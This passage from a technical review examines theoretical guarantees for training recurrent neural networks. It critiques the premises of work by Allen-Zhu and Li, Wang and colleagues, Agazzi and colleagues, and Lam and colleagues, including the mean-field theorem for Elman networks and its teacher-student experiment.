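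The same recurrent weights must work at every position, so the construction assigns different neurons to different positions. It multiplies the inputs by a small factor, which means that at most neurons the signal from the previous state determines whether the neuron is active. For position i, it uses the few neurons where that signal is close to zero and the new input determines their activity. At other positions, these neurons usually receive a stronger signal from the state, so they hardly respond to the input.

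For a polynomial of degree k and sequences of length L, the complexity of the class is of order (C√L)ᵏ, where C is a large constant. The number of samples grows with the square of this complexity, so a cubic contributes a factor of L³, multiplied by a further polynomial in L. Functions such as sin and tanh can be approximated closely enough by a polynomial of degree about log(1/ε), so the exponent of L grows slowly as ε shrinks. Older generalization bounds could grow like 2^(L/2) for random ReLU networks, which is about 10¹⁵ at L = 100. The polynomial bound is also impractical. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest 10⁴ as an example of C, which alone contributes a factor of 10²⁴ for a cubic.

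For some targets, a richer choice of Φ does not reduce the approximation error. Suppose each input is an independent random sign and the target is the product of the last two signs before position j. Any sum of functions that each depend on only one sign is uncorrelated with this product, so the best such sum under squared loss is zero. OPT then equals the target's variance, and the guaranteed error is no lower than the error from always predicting zero.

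### Interactions between positions

*On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) extends training guarantees to functions of several input positions at once, of the form ψ(β·[x_{l₁}, …, x_{l_N}]). The product of two signs a and b belongs to this class because it equals 2((a + b)/2)² − 1. The paper also removes the requirement that inputs be very small.

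Their theorem is also narrower because it assumes realizability. Labels are ±1, and some function F* in the class must satisfy yF*(x) ≥ 1 on every example. The share of wrong predictions on new sequences, averaged over training, is then at most of order 𝒞²/n up to logarithms, where 𝒞 is the complexity of F*. Reducing this bound tenfold takes ten times as much data, whereas reducing ε tenfold in Allen-Zhu and Li's bound takes a hundred times as much. The two theorems bound different errors, but the faster rate is typical of realizable classification.

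The complexity is polynomial in L if the function involves few positions or if its positions are close together. The function can therefore depend on a pair of inputs at opposite ends of the sequence. The proof relies on showing that a certain correlation between gradients shrinks only polynomially with L, whereas a simple estimate gives 2^(−L).

For the product of the last two signs in a sequence of ten, the formula for nearby positions gives 𝒞² ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants. Memorizing all 1,024 possible sequences would take far less data. Wang and colleagues also say that their complexity measure can handle arctan(z/2), unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's. But their theorem requires evaluating the function's power series at √L or beyond, where it diverges for L ≥ 4, so one would first have to replace the function with a polynomial.

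### A mean-field theorem for Elman networks

An Elman network has the form of an echo state network, but training also adjusts its input and recurrent weights. At the mean-field scaling, neuron i receives

gᵢ(t) = uᵢ·xₜ + (1/m) Σⱼ wᵢⱼσ(gⱼ(t − 1))

and the output is the average of aᵢσ(gᵢ(L)) over the neurons. Agazzi, Lu and Mukherjee (2023), in *Global Optimality of Elman-type RNNs in the Mean-Field Regime*, prove that if training an infinitely wide network of this kind converges, the loss tends to zero. Besides technical conditions, the theorem has these premises:

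- The target depends only on a window of inputs of fixed length.
- A fixed continuous map T generates the inputs, so that xₜ₊₁ = T(xₜ).
- Sums of neurons σ(u·x) can approximate every square-integrable function of one input.
- The initial weights are so diverse that every input vector u, together with every bounded pattern of incoming and outgoing recurrent weights, has neurons close to it.
- Training slows each recurrent weight as it approaches a limit R and never lets it pass.

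Convergence means that the speeds of the output weights tend to zero uniformly over the neurons and that all weights approach limits in mean square. The rest of the proof follows the feedforward argument, in which a residual uncorrelated with every available neuron must be zero.

As in the feedforward case, assuming convergence also assumes realizability, because the weights can converge in this sense only if the target equals an infinitely wide network whose output weights have finite mean square.

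The assumption about T is also strong, because it makes every input in the window a function of the oldest one. The target therefore depends on only d numbers, rather than on a sequence of independent inputs. If T is invertible, the newest input also determines all the others, and a network without memory could in principle compute the target.

Agazzi and colleagues name tanh as an activation that satisfies the condition on sums of neurons. However, their network has no biases, so each neuron tanh(u·x) is an odd function of x, and sums of such neurons cannot approximate even functions if the inputs are symmetric around zero. Adding a constant input coordinate fixes this.

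### Independent weights and bounded weights

Independent random weights violate the diversity premise. As in deep feedforward networks at this scaling, they give every neuron the same recurrent term, the mean weight times the mean activity. At every step, the network's state then depends on the past only through this one number, or not at all if the mean weight is zero. The diverse initialization avoids this bottleneck by giving different neurons different weighted averages of the previous state.

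The limit R on the recurrent weights is meant to ensure that the training equations have a solution. Because the same weights act at every step, these equations are not Lipschitz, and without a limit the standard theorems do not guarantee that a solution exists. But the limit rules out proofs of universality like Cybenko's, which need hidden weights of unlimited size.

Agazzi and colleagues' new proof uses small weights instead. Like the neurons that store past inputs in Gonon and Ortega's construction, each neuron passes on a weak signal almost unchanged in shape, provided that σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) ≠ 0. The output weights are unbounded, so they can amplify the signal at the end. If each of ten steps reduces the signal tenfold, the output weights must amplify it by a factor of 10¹⁰. Universality therefore still holds with the limit on recurrent weights, but possibly with a very large norm.

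### The teacher–student experiment

Agazzi and colleagues tested the theorem with a tanh teacher network of width 15 and a student of width 1,000. The data were 8,192 sequences of ten points on a circle, each point one radian past the last. They trained the student by gradient descent on the full dataset and repeated the experiment with new teachers, data and initial weights. They present the error curves as support for the theorem.

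The target is itself a recurrent network, so the experiment covers only the realizable case, in the strict sense that a finite network equals the target. It also barely tests memory. Rotation of a circle is invertible, so the newest point determines the whole sequence. The teacher's recurrent weights have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so each step typically at least halves the influence of earlier inputs, and the first of ten points has almost no effect on the output. The student starts with independent weights, which do not satisfy the diversity premise. Its success therefore suggests that training can work without this premise on an easy target, but does not test the theorem under the conditions it assumes.

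### Later work on the premises

In *Kernel Limit of Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Ergodic Data Sequences* (2023, revised 2025), Lam, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos avoid several of these premises in the kernel regime. The network's initial weights are independent, its memory has no fixed length, and its inputs come from a random process that may depend on unobserved variables. The labels can be noisy, and the target need not belong to any infinite-width class. They prove that the limiting network's average loss decreases throughout training, which does not imply that it reaches zero.

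In exchange, they simplify the recurrent weights so that every neuron receives the same weighted average of the previous state. The past again enters the network through a single number, this time by design. Memory must also be weak, which with tanh means that every initial recurrent weight must be smaller than about 0.71 in absolute value before division by the width.

Changing the scaling is another way to avoid the bottleneck. If the recurrent weights are of order 1/√m instead of 1/m, the sum of m independent terms keeps random fluctuations of order one, which differ between neurons. The theorem by Chen and colleagues relies on this scaling, but it concerns feedforward networks, whose layers do not share weights. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) studies feature learning in recurrent networks by connecting them to Bayesian inference, and notes that theories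 of the training dynamics need simplifying assumptions or lead to complicated expressions. None of these works proves that gradient descent with feature learning reaches zero loss in an Elman network with independent initial weights and unrestricted recurrent connections.
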